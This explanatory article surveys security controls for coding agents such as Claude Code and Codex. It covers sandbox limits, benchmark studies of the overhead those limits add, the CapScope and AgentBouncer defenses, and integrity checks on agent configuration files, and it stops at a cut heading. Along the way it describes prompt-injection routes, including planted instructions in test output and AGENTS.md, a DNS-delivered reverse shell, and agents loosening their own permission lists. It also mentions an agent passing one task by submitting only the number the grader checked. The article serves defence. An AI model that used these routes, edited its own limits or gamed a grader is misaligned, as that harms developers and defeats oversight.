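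Users can also exempt particular commands from the sandbox, and the risk depends on what the command reads. Docker Compose, for example, reads its configuration from a file in the project folder. If a user exempts it, the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then run the command outside. Claude Code protects its own configuration by blocking sandboxed commands from writing to its settings, hooks and MCP declarations. Users can lift this protection only by turning off file isolation entirely.

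Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* (June 2026 version), its limits apply to Codex's built-in file operations and to the commands it starts, such as git, package managers and test runners. The standard mode lets Codex edit files in the workspace and requires approval for anything beyond it, so it would stop both attempts to write to .zshrc. Network access is also off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The sandbox page doesn't mention hooks or MCP servers, so the sandbox may not cover them. A harmless hook that tries to create an empty file outside the workspace would show whether the sandbox covers hooks in a given version.

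Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for unattended work and recommends enclosing the whole agent. Even then, the sandbox runtime on Linux lists the files to protect only at launch, so it doesn't protect a repository that the agent downloads during the session. Anthropic also warns that an agent with write access to the harness's configuration could leave behind a hook that runs unrestricted the next time someone starts Claude Code normally.

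### What the limits cost an agent's work

Applying a rule takes five milliseconds. The restriction itself is a larger burden, because an agent that can't install a tool in the usual place has to find another way. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this burden in *Permission Denied*, using a test system called Boundary-Bench. They work for Accomplish AI, which also funded the study.

They paired twelve models with harnesses and gave each pair the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of command-line jobs such as building old software or setting up a web server. Each pair tried every task three times at each of three policy levels, which makes 9,612 trials. At the first level the agent worked as root, the administrator account, with an open network and a writable file system. The second level took away root. The third added three sets of restrictions:

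- The network reached only 205 approved domains and the model provider's own.
- The file system was read-only except for the workspace, temporary folders and the harness's own folders.
- The kernel blocked every route back to administrator rights.

Nobody told the agents about the limits. When an agent hit one, it got an ordinary error message. Before each run, the test system checked that every limit worked.

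Under the strictest policy, all twelve pairs solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The two losses did not go together, as four of the pairs show:

| Model and harness | Success as root | Success without root | Success under strictest policy | Rise in cost, root to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
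| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |

Grok 4.5 kept most of its success at a much higher cost. When Davidovich and colleagues moved it to the Codex harness, it lost 13.9 points and its cost rose by 98%, so the result depends on both the model and the harness. With three trials per task, small differences between model and harness pairs mean little.

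Part of the measured loss was unavoidable. Seven tasks cannot be solved without breaking the policy, six of them because they require writing to a read-only system folder. The agent still passed the seventh in 13 attempts by submitting the expected number, which was all the marking program checked. The team showed that the other 82 tasks can be solved under the strictest policy, using the benchmark's own solutions for 50 and writing new ones for 32. On those 82 tasks, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

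The benchmark's marking caused some of the remaining loss. In one task, agents built the SQLite database in the workspace, as instructed, but the marking program looked for it elsewhere. Under the strictest policy, no attempts passed the original check, but 80.6% passed once the team corrected it to look in the workspace too. The headline figures use the original checks, so they slightly overstate the loss.

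The loss was mostly in tasks whose usual solution breaks under the policy. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, average success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 whose original solution still worked, it went from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be noise. Before deployment, an organisation can run a project's normal build and tests under the proposed limits. If they pass, the agent will probably lose little. Otherwise, permitting a folder or preinstalling a tool may take less effort than letting the agent look for a workaround.

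Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. Nearly all the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. The team ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy, and as many times with no limits. Under the policy, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, while success held steady on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all of the added cost came from workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source because the agent could not install it. These workarounds stayed within the policy, but an agent this persistent might find a route that a harness's check misses even with no attacker involved, which is another reason to enforce limits in the kernel.

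### How much of the cost comes from file limits

Boundary-Bench can't isolate the effect of file limits on success, because its strictest level tightened file, network and privilege rules together. Most of the drop in success came at the intermediate level, which only removed root. There, success fell by 9.0 to 15.3 points across the twelve pairs. Moving to the strictest level then changed success by between +1.9 and −5.6 points, which is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

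When developers run an agent under their own account, it normally doesn't have root, so most of the measured drop wouldn't be a new loss for them. Removing root is also partly a file limit, though, because an ordinary user can't write to system folders.

The records of blocked actions also suggest that the separate file rules caused little disruption. In the trials with complete records, the strictest policy blocked 5,800 actions, of which 5,250 were network requests and only 158 were file operations. Agents repeatedly retried blocked network requests but never retried a blocked write. However, counting blocked actions understates the disruption, because one blocked write can lead an agent to rebuild an entire toolchain.

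Davidovich and colleagues ran no attacks and say they measured the policy's overhead, not its security value. A defender against prompt injection would choose a stricter policy. Theirs let agents read every file that ordinary permissions allow, so the study doesn't show how much overhead comes from keeping an agent away from credentials. It also left the harness's folder writable, including .claude for Claude Code and .codex for Codex, although NVIDIA lists blocking writes to agent configuration among its mandatory controls. Protecting those files would probably add little overhead, because few programming tasks require an agent to change its own settings.

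## Which files an agent may read and write

A sandbox only enforces the rules it is given, so someone has to decide which files an agent needs. This is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent takes requests in ordinary language, and each one may require different files. Rules broad enough for every task give the agent more access than most tasks need, but someone would have to write narrower rules for each task.

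### NVIDIA's four tiers

NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance of January 2026 uses fixed rules and leaves unusual cases to the developer. NVIDIA sorts file operations into four tiers:

1. The organisation denies access to critical files outside the workspace. Neither a developer's own settings nor an approval can override the denial.
2. The agent reads and writes freely inside the workspace, except that it can't write to configuration files.
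3. A short list of exceptions allows particular operations, such as reading the one SSH key that the agent needs to reach GitLab.
4. The harness refuses everything else unless the developer approves that one action.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade a library. The agent edits the source files and the lockfile without asking, because they are in the workspace. It fetches a private package with the GitLab key, which is on the list of exceptions. When it tries to change a neighbouring project that uses the same library, the harness asks the developer for approval. An installer then tries to add a line to .zshrc. The sandbox blocks this even though the line may be harmless, so a developer who wants it has to add it by hand. The sandbox also blocks changes to hooks and other agent configuration, which NVIDIA wants only people to edit.

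The protected files fall into a few classes, and an attacker gains something different from each:

| Files | What an attacker gains by writing | What an attacker gains by reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shell startup files, such as .zshrc | Commands that run whenever the developer opens a terminal | Details of the developer's set-up |
| Settings for git and the download tool curl | Traffic that goes to the attacker's server | Addresses of internal servers |
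| Personal program folders | A fake copy of Python or Node that runs in place of the real one | A list of installed tools |
| Agent configuration | Hooks that run outside the sandbox, looser command rules, lasting instructions | Knowledge of which commands run without approval |
| Credentials, such as SSH keys and .env files | A login for the attacker's own key | Access to other systems |

Most of these writes take effect only later, and the program that runs then may be outside any sandbox. Agent configuration in a workspace can also spread, because everyone who clones a repository gets the hooks committed to it. Some workspaces hold the lists of commands that an agent may run without asking, so an agent that can edit those lists can loosen its own limits.

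### What Codex and Claude Code protect by default

*Codex CLI Permission Profiles* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex keeps the .git, .agents and .codex folders in the workspace read-only even when the rest is writable. OpenAI's *Permissions* confirms this for .codex and explains how developers can write their own profiles, which are named sets of file and network rules. A profile that extends the built-in workspace profile keeps the protection unless the developer overrides it. OpenAI advises against starting from an empty profile, because the developer would have to restore such protections one by one.

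Claude Code's list is longer. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, a vendor's guide to the product, names the folders that hold settings for git, several editors, development containers and package managers, as well as Claude's own folder. It also names individual files, including .bashrc, .zshrc, .npmrc and .mcp.json. Anthropic says Claude Code doesn't automatically approve writes to protected paths, except in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, and in planning sessions where bypass mode is available. This is weaker than NVIDIA's rule because a developer who sees a prompt can still approve the write.

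Neither list names AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, although NVIDIA counts instruction files as configuration that an agent must not change. The malicious library in NVIDIA's demonstration created an AGENTS.md in the workspace, and neither list would have stopped it. Developers often ask an agent to draft or update its instruction file, which may be why the products leave it writable. A developer who doesn't do this can block changes to the file. A Codex profile can make a single path read-only, and Anthropic's *permission modes* states that a deny rule holds in every mode, including bypass. In Claude Code, the shell sandbox needs a matching rule to block writes by a running test. The developer can also test whether the rule prevents the creation of a missing file, since the library created one.

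Claude Code prevents a repository from choosing a weaker permission mode. If a project's settings file sets bypass mode or auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in the developer's place, Claude Code ignores that setting. Otherwise, anyone who could commit a settings file could turn off approval prompts for everyone who opened the project.

### Approval as a weak point

NVIDIA's fourth tier works only if developers read each request before they approve it. The guidance warns of habituation, in which people who see many prompts begin to approve them without looking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read plans more critically than commands.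 The high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, though, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands.

Anthropic also tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in the session, and about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts. Developers at work may refuse more often, because the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it published to justify replacing manual approval with auto mode.

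The 17% matters more for policy design than the fall to 5%. If most people approve a dangerous command before they have had time to tire of prompts, showing fewer prompts won't solve the problem, so any action that must never happen needs a rule that always denies it.

Remembered approvals are risky, as NVIDIA warns. If a developer allows one legitimate change to .zshrc and the harness remembers the approval, planted text can later make the agent change the file again without asking the developer.

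In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says 5% allow any command and another 43% allow a whole interpreter, such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad as allowing every command, because a Python program can read an SSH key or rewrite .zshrc. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

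Auto mode is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in current versions of Claude Code. It ignores remembered rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run. Its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the output of tools, so text planted in a file can't reach it directly. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond its instructions, it missed 17%, often because it treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic says a user who carefully reviews every action would arguably be worse off switching to auto mode.

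Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts against each of three recent Claude models succeeded. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models. The attacks used browser tools. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, so an attacker who adapts to the current models might do better.

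### Limits on reading

Write limits protect files from tampering, but protecting secrets takes read limits too, because an agent that can't write to the SSH folder can still copy a private key from it. NVIDIA makes limits on writing outside the workspace mandatory but only recommends limits on reading there. Read limits are harder to set because ordinary programs need shared libraries and other files across the computer, and a sandbox may need the developer's shell settings to reproduce the usual environment. NVIDIA suggests allowing such reads while the sandbox starts and blocking them afterwards.

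A Codex profile can set a path to read, write (which includes reading) or deny (which blocks both). A more specific rule overrides a broader one, and deny takes precedence if two rules name the same path. A developer can therefore make the workspace writable but deny every .env file in it, or deny a folder but allow access to one part of it.

Before the sandbox starts on Linux or Windows, Codex may have to search for the files that match a pattern, and the developer can limit how many folders deep it searches. A secret below that depth would presumably stay readable, and so might one that a program creates during the session. A rule for an exact path avoids the search.

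Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for Codex users, warned in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on the computer, regardless of its configuration. OpenAI labels its permission profiles a beta feature that may change. A developer can test whether a read restriction works by putting a dummy secret in a denied folder and asking the agent to run a command that prints it.

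File access rules don't protect every secret. Developers often keep API keys in environment variables, which a program inherits from the program that started it. A test can read those variables without opening a file.

### Mozilla's demonstration and the network

A stolen secret is of little use to an attacker until it leaves the computer, so a network limit can contain the damage when a read limit fails. A network limit also controls what comes in. In the demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN programme, described in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), Claude Code met an error while setting up a project and ran the fix given in the error message. The fix started a script that looked up a configuration value in DNS, the directory that translates internet names into addresses and can also store short texts. The attacker controlled the DNS entry and had stored a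 command in it, which the script ran. The command connected the developer's computer to the attacker's server and gave the attacker a live terminal under the developer's account.

The command was never in the repository, so the attacker could replace it at any time by editing the DNS entry, without making a commit that others could inspect.

Write limits alone would have stopped the attacker in this case from changing .zshrc, but not from copying the source code, SSH keys and every API key in the environment. Read limits would have protected the SSH keys, but not the source code, which the agent needs to read, or the environment, which its programs inherit. Limiting network access to approved servers would have prevented the terminal connection.

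The network limit has to cover DNS too. If the sandbox blocks unknown servers but allows every DNS query, the attacker's command still arrives and runs, and the queries can carry stolen data out. NVIDIA recommends sending queries only to designated resolvers, the servers that answer DNS queries. This generally helps only if the resolver refuses unfamiliar names, because an ordinary resolver would pass the query on to the attacker's server.

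Attackers can also send stolen data to an approved server if anyone can upload to it. The Miasma worm sent credentials to public GitHub repositories, so a rule that allowed all of GitHub would not have blocked it. Codex lets developers approve individual domains, but approving a domain allows access to both the developer's repository and an attacker's on the same site.

0DIN recommends that agents show what a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything they download. This would help careful readers, but many people would approve the longer prompt too. The attacker could also change the DNS entry between the preview and the run, unless the harness ran exactly the text it had shown. 0DIN sells a security scanner for AI systems, and its post describes a single demonstration without a success rate.

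### Credentials for one task at a time

An attacker can't steal a credential that the agent's environment doesn't contain. NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task requires. An agent fixing a failing test may need none, while one opening a pull request needs a token for one repository but not the developer's cloud keys.

NVIDIA prefers that credentials come from a broker, a service that issues short-lived tokens on demand. A stolen token then expires soon and gives access only to what the task required. A stricter design would keep the token outside the sandbox and attach it to approved requests there, so the agent could use the token but not copy it. In either case, planted text could still make the agent misuse the token during the task, for example to change the repository the token covers.

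Old sandboxes undermine this arrangement because they accumulate cached credentials and code from earlier projects. NVIDIA recommends creating a new sandbox for each task, or destroying and rebuilding a long-lived one on a schedule, such as weekly.

### CapScope: permissions fixed before the agent reads anything

NVIDIA's rules stay the same for every task, so the agent usually has more access than it needs. Bouras and colleagues built a harness extension called CapScope that makes a separate set of rules for each task and for each agent working on it. CapScope uses a model to predict what access a task needs. Planted text can mislead a model, so CapScope has the model make its prediction before it reads any text that an attacker might have planted.

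Each rule is a capability, a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a scope predicate, a test that returns true or false for the details of an action. When the model proposes a tool call, the harness looks for a capability with the same type of effect whose test returns true, and refuses the call if there is none. For example, the capability (write, "at or below src/") covers editing src/parser.py but not editing README.md or running a command that deletes src/parser.py.

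The harness checks what a path or command means rather than how it is spelled. For a path, it first resolves shortcuts and links to find the real location, then checks whether that location is inside the permitted folder. For a command, it splits the line into its parts and checks each one, so permission to run the test program pytest doesn't extend to a second command on the same line. The harness stores the capabilities outside the model's context, where the model can't read or change them.

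A task then goes through three steps:

1. **Minting.** A model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which permissions the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as the task's ceiling.
2. **Derivation.** When the main agent, or orchestrator, gives part of the work to a sub-agent, it requests permissions for it. The harness grants only those that fall within the ceiling.
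3. **Invocation.** Before every tool call, the harness checks the capabilities of the particular agent that made it.

Under the derivation rule, a requested capability (*e*, φ′) falls within an existing capability (*e*, φ) if both have the same type of effect and φ′(*a*) implies φ(*a*) for every possible action *a*. Permission to write anywhere in src can therefore become permission to write src/parser.py, but never the reverse. Since only minting creates permissions, and it happens before the agent reads a file, text in a file can't give the agent broader permissions. The harness could ask the user to approve an extra capability later, but the experiments didn't allow this.

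The login example, in which test output contained a planted notice with instructions to replace a signing key, shows why each agent needs its own permissions. The task requires running tests and editing source files, so a single policy has to allow both, and the agent that reads the notice can also change the key. CapScope lets one sub-agent, the runner, read and run the tests, and another, the patcher, edit the source. The runner reads the notice and may well try to change the key, but it has no capability to write.

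Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three other policies. For each of their five Python repairs, they planted instructions at each of the five entry points in a workspace, from the README to the test output. They ran each combination three times, for 75 runs per policy and 300 in total. The planted instructions were to take plausible actions that the repair didn't need, such as running a tool in the project or writing to a project file. Every policy used the same model and the same four roles: an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests.

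| Policy | Injected action executed | Repairs completed | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of dangerous paths and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list barely helped, because it covered obvious hazards such as .env files, while the attacks used ordinary operations inside the project. NVIDIA's second tier would probably have done little better against most of these actions, since it also lets agents work freely in the workspace. The shared policy removed permissions that the task didn't need, but it left every agent with all the permissions that at least one of them needed.

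CapScope did not make the model harder to fool. The model proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness blocked it in nearly all of them. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the orchestrator normally reads. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways for an attack to get through. A sub-agent may receive more than it needs, such as a whole folder instead of one file. Planted text may also influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that the sub-agent receives a permission the attacker wants. In both cases, the action must be within the task's ceiling.

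CapScope completed as many repairs as the shared policy and four fewer than the agents without limits. In two of its seven failures, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source, so the repair was impossible. In two others, the runner found the right edit but it never reached the patcher. In the remaining three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time.

The larger drawback was the added time. Runs with limits took on average more than twice as long as runs without them, although five runs that reached the 15-minute cut-off raised that average. The median was 208 seconds. The model proposed the attack in 34 runs and tried more than once in 27 of them, and each refusal added another turn. A developer who was present could have ended the session after the first refusal.

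The tests used small tasks and one model, so the numbers may not hold for a large migration, where it is harder to predict which files the agent will need. Nobody tested planted instructions in file names, the only part of the repository given to the minting model. CapScope checks only tool calls, so it still needs a sandbox underneath. A permitted test run can execute malicious project code, and permitted search commands can read files outside the agent's read scope.

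### AgentBouncer: a model that judges each access

Any policy fixed in advance will sometimes block a step that the task turns out to need. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) instead lets a model decide during the task which steps to allow. It pauses system calls before they take effect, as Sandlock's supervisor does, so it can check what a running test or MCP server tries to do. CapScope could check only the command that started the test.

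A simple command can produce thousands of system calls, and checking each one with a model would take hours. AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision from the same task and then checks a list of 60 rules for routine operations, such as reading shared libraries. Only the remaining calls go to the model, an average of 7.8 out of 28,167 in normal tasks.

The model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the file or network address involved. It judges whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. It refuses anything unsafe, and requires more certainty that an access is safe when the need for it is less obvious. For example, it should allow a write to .bashrc if the user has asked the agent to add a folder to the terminal's search path, but refuse the same write during an edit to a README, a distinction a fixed rule can't make.

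Joos and Pradel tested 340 attacks, which combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching the agent: instructions in the task description, a malicious tool, a script already on the computer, and tests in the repository that triggered the attack. AgentBouncer reduced the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59% overall, and from 100% to 7.06% for attacks that ran through the repository's own tests. The unprotected rate is far above the rates for planted text in other studies of current models, partly because half of the attacks put instructions directly into the user's request and the rest didn't require the model to do anything unusual.

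AgentBouncer added moderate overhead. On tasks without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% with supervision and 71.47% without it, a difference that could easily be noise. The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost about a third of a cent more. AgentBouncer wrongly refused something in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of calls failed as a result, because most programs can continue after a single refusal.

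When Joos and Pradel turned off the model and denied everything outside the 60 rules, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. They present this as evidence that fixed policies can't suit open-ended work. The comparison is needlessly harsh because the rules didn't let the agent write to the repository, which NVIDIA's second tier allows without asking. With that one permission added to the fixed policy, the agent would have solved many more tasks.

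Attackers can influence some of the input to AgentBouncer's model, whereas they can't change CapScope's ceiling after it freezes. Attacks that began with text in the user's task succeeded in 14.12% of cases, twice the rate of attacks that began elsewhere. Most of the attacks that succeeded involved actions that didn't look clearly harmful, such as reading a configuration file. AgentBouncer also shows the model which file a program opens, but not what the program writes. Five of the 20 attempts to put malicious code in .bashrc succeeded. NVIDIA's fixed denial would have stopped all five. AgentBouncer supports such denials, but the experiments used none.

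The attack success rates of 4% for CapScope and 10.59% for AgentBouncer don't show which is safer, because the tests used different attacks, agents and models. The two could work together, with CapScope setting a fixed limit on which tool calls each agent can make and AgentBouncer judging what the permitted commands do.

### A harmful edit to a permitted file

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the login check in auth.py, and a comment in that file describes a weaker check as a project requirement. The agent fixes the check and weakens it in the same edit. File access limits would allow this edit because the task requires writing to auth.py and the agent has permission to do so.

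NVIDIA's policy allows the edit because the file is in the workspace, and the guidance explicitly excludes manipulated output as the user's responsibility. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode lets ordinary edits inside the project pass without a classifier check. CapScope allows the edit because the patcher has permission to write there. AgentBouncer would detect a program opening auth.py for a task about auth.py, but its model would not receive the new text. Even if it did, the harm would occur only after the team released the code.

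Narrower write permissions help when the harmful edit is in a different file from the one the agent needs to edit. CapScope blocked the change to the signing key because the runner, rather than the patcher, had read the notice. If the patcher had read it, permission to write anywhere in src would have allowed the change, but permission to write only auth.py would not have. A team can also keep keys and permission tables out of the folders agents normally edit, or make those files read-only except in tasks that concern them.

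Somebody has to judge the content of the file that the task does concern. Anthropic exempts project edits from the classifier because developers can review them through version control. That review has to use the diff, because the planted text that changed the code can also change the agent's summary of it, as it did in NVIDIA's demonstration.

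## Keeping configuration files identical to an approved version

By default, Codex and Claude Code both let an agent rewrite its own instruction file, and a git pull can also change the file without any action by the agent. An integrity control covers both cases by blocking or revealing any difference between a file and its approved version. In the strict form, the harness loads a file only if its content matches the approved version exactly.

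Integrity checking differs from access control, which decides who may write to a file. Suppose a team lets only its lead developer edit AGENTS.md. An attacker who steals the developer's access token can edit the file without breaking that rule, but an integrity check would detect that the new content doesn't match the approved version. A file that passes the check can still be unsafe. If the approved AGENTS.md tells agents to skip the security tests, the check still passes, because it shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone approved it.

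### Three approved files and four changes

The simplest integrity control is a list of hashes. Take a Codex project with three configuration files. AGENTS.md contains the instructions, .codex/config.toml declares an MCP server, and .codex/hooks.json declares a hook that rejects dangerous commands before Codex runs them. Developers start Codex through a small launcher program, which does the checking:

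1. A developer reads the three files and approves them.
2. The launcher computes a hash of each file with SHA-256, a standard method for which nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. It saves the paths and hashes in a list.
3. Before each session, the launcher computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.
4. If everything matches, it starts Codex. Otherwise it stops and shows the developer what changed.

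The agent must not be able to write to the list of approved hashes, because a program that altered AGENTS.md could then also replace that file's hash. According to OpenAI's *Codex*, the sandbox on a developer's computer typically limits the agent to the current workspace, so the agent could not change a list stored in a system folder. Hooks and MCP servers may run outside the sandbox, so the list and the launcher should also belong to an administrator account.

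Now suppose four changes arrive through git pull, one at a time. In the first, an attacker edits one byte of AGENTS.md, raising the login attempt limit for new code from 5 to 9. The new hash is completely different from the old one, so the launcher stops.

The second change adds another AGENTS.md in a subfolder called payments. All three recorded hashes still match, so a launcher that checks only the listed files starts the session. NVIDIA notes that these files can be anywhere in a Codex container, so the launcher has to search the whole project for files that Codex would load and reject any that aren't on the list. The search requires an up-to-date set of the names and locations of files that Codex loads. Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in September 2026, according to KIberblick, so a similar check written for Claude Code in August could have missed an added AGENTS.md.

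The third change deletes hooks.json. A launcher that hashes only the files present would verify the other two and start a session without the hook that rejects dangerous commands. The list therefore has to record which files must exist as well as what they contain.

The fourth change is a legitimate one, in which a colleague adds the project's new test command to AGENTS.md. The launcher stops as it did for the attacker's edit, and someone has to review the difference and record the new hash. They can't delegate this to the agent, because an attacker could use planted text to make it approve malicious changes.

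Even a complete list of configuration files can leave out the code they run. If hooks.json is set to make Codex run a script, an attacker can rewrite the script without changing hooks.json. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, a report from the security vendor Mindgard, recommends also hashing the files that the configuration refers to. This works for a short script but becomes impractical if the script calls the project's own code, which changes every day.

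### Signing the list

A team with twenty developers would need to update twenty lists after each legitimate edit. A digital signature lets the team keep one list in the repository instead. A reviewer signs the list with a private key, and each developer's launcher checks the signature with the matching public key, stored outside the workspace. Anyone can still edit the list, but only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that the launcher accepts.

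The reviewer's private signing key can't be on a computer where an agent might read it. A separate signing service or a hardware key would keep it out of reach. A list that the reviewer signed last year also remains valid, so an attacker could restore it along with last year's files and bring back a weakness that the team has since fixed. A version number inside the signed list prevents this if the launcher refuses any list with a lower number than the last one it accepted.

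### Settings from outside the repository

An organisation can configure the harness to ignore the project's settings instead of checking them. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes how to do this in Claude Code. An administrator writes a settings file and puts it in a system folder on each computer. Claude Code reads the file at startup and gives it priority over almost everything else.

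A developer's own settings aren't enough because they have the lowest priority. Anthropic ranks managed settings first, followed by command-line options, local project settings, shared project settings and the developer's user settings. A repository can contain both kinds of project settings, so a cloned repository can switch on a feature that the developer switched off in the user settings.

Permission rules work differently because Claude Code merges them across all levels, so a managed list of allowed commands leaves a project's own allow rules in force. To make Claude Code ignore permission rules from anywhere else, the administrator has to turn on a separate lock. Similar locks restrict which hooks run and limit MCP servers to those on the administrator's list. The broadest lock can block skills, subagents, hooks and MCP servers from both user and project sources.

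Mistakes in deployment can weaken the policy. An organisation can deliver managed settings from Anthropic's servers, through a device management system or as a file. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains a policy and ignores most settings from the others without warning. An administrator who adds one minor setting in the web console could therefore disable most of a policy file. The status command shows which source is active. Claude Code ignores a file with broken JSON syntax, but it treats an invalid value for any of several important locks as the strictest value.

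The choice of source also affects how hard the policy is to evade. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls delivery from its servers "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because users of unmanaged computers can bypass it without administrator rights. A program that the agent starts outside a sandbox could presumably do the same. The first session on a new computer may also open before the settings arrive, and an automated job that uses a key from Anthropic's developer console doesn't receive the organisation's Claude settings. Anthropic recommends device management for stronger enforcement because the operating system can then protect the settings from the user, although a developer with administrator rights can still edit them.

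OpenAI's *Hooks* describes a comparable mechanism in Codex, which lets administrators define hooks centrally and make Codex skip all others. Codex doesn't distribute the scripts that these hooks run, so the organisation has to install them and keep them unchanged by other means.

### Read-only mounts and Santa

A team that runs its agent in a container can mount read-only copies of the approved configuration files over the ones in the project. Mounting a file makes it appear at a chosen path, and a read-only mount lets programs read the file but not change it. The agent then reads the approved AGENTS.md whatever the repository contains, and the kernel blocks writes to that file from the agent, its tests and anything else in the container. The mount doesn't prevent the second change in the example, because the payments folder is still writable and a program can create a new AGENTS.md there.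 Mounting the whole project read-only would prevent that but would also stop the agent from doing its work.

NVIDIA suggests using Santa, an open-source endpoint security tool, to enforce the integrity of AGENTS.md on macOS. According to North Pole Security's *Santa*, the tool monitors file access and uses a local database to decide what to allow. Each rule specifies paths, programs and how to handle an attempted access, according to North Pole Security's *File-Access Authorization*. To protect AGENTS.md, an administrator could let every program read the file but allow only the team's text editor, identified by its code signature, to write to it. Santa would then block any attempt by a test to change the file.

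This is access control, because Santa checks which program is writing to the file and not what it writes. If git is on the list of allowed programs, a pull can bring in a malicious AGENTS.md and an agent can use git to change the file, but without git on the list, developers can't pull legitimate updates to it.

Santa's defaults and patterns limit it further:

- A new rule only logs violations unless the administrator turns blocking on.
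- Patterns can't express "every AGENTS.md at any depth". A rule can cover everything inside a folder, but that would include the source code.
- Santa expands patterns when it loads the policy and periodically afterwards, so a pattern may not yet cover a folder that someone has just created.
- It can't reliably monitor a file through hard links, which are additional names for the same file, if they existed before the rule. Rules also have to use a file's real path, because Santa doesn't support monitoring through symbolic links.

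Santa is suited to protecting a few known files at fixed locations, such as the hash list itself or a developer's personal agent settings. It runs only on macOS, so it couldn't have protected the Linux container in NVIDIA's demonstration.

### Who approves a change

Each of these mechanisms needs an approved version to enforce, and in a shared project the natural place to approve one is the pull request. OWASP recommends reviewing changes to instruction files as strictly as changes to the automated build and requiring explicit approval for each one. On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file assigns paths to people. If the main branch requires their approval, GitHub won't merge a change to AGENTS.md until one of the file's owners approves it. OWASP also recommends an automated check that flags such changes in every pull request, so that reviewers don't miss them in a long list of edited files.

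Mindgard considers review insufficient. In its example, a pull request contains forty files, and one of them changes a single word in an MCP declaration. A reviewer may not know that this word determines which program starts on every developer's computer. Assigning the file an owner partly addresses this, because GitHub then asks a particular person to review the change, but that person still has to understand the file. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an owner, or a pull request could remove the requirement for later ones.

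Review also covers only the changes submitted for it, so it wouldn't have stopped the Miasma worm from pushing to a branch that accepted direct changes. It doesn't cover files that a program creates on a developer's computer either, unless someone commits them.

### The gap between the check and the use

The launcher checks the files before a session, but Codex opens them afterwards and may find more files while it works. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The malicious AGENTS.md in NVIDIA's demonstration appeared during this gap.

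Checking again before every command narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A single test run could write the file, start another program that reads it, and delete it before the next check. To close the gap, the harness has to read each file once, hash the content, and pass that same content to the model. Sandlock's supervisor uses the same method for network addresses. An outside launcher can't close the gap because the harness opens the file again after the launcher checks it.

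Even a strict harness can't keep the text from the model entirely. The agent may list the folder, notice an unfamiliar AGENTS.md and open it like any other document. The model would then receive the text as command output rather than project guidance, which might make it less likely to obey the text but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Blocking writes to instruction files during the session therefore also helps, provided the block covers files that don't exist yet.

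### What a trust prompt admits

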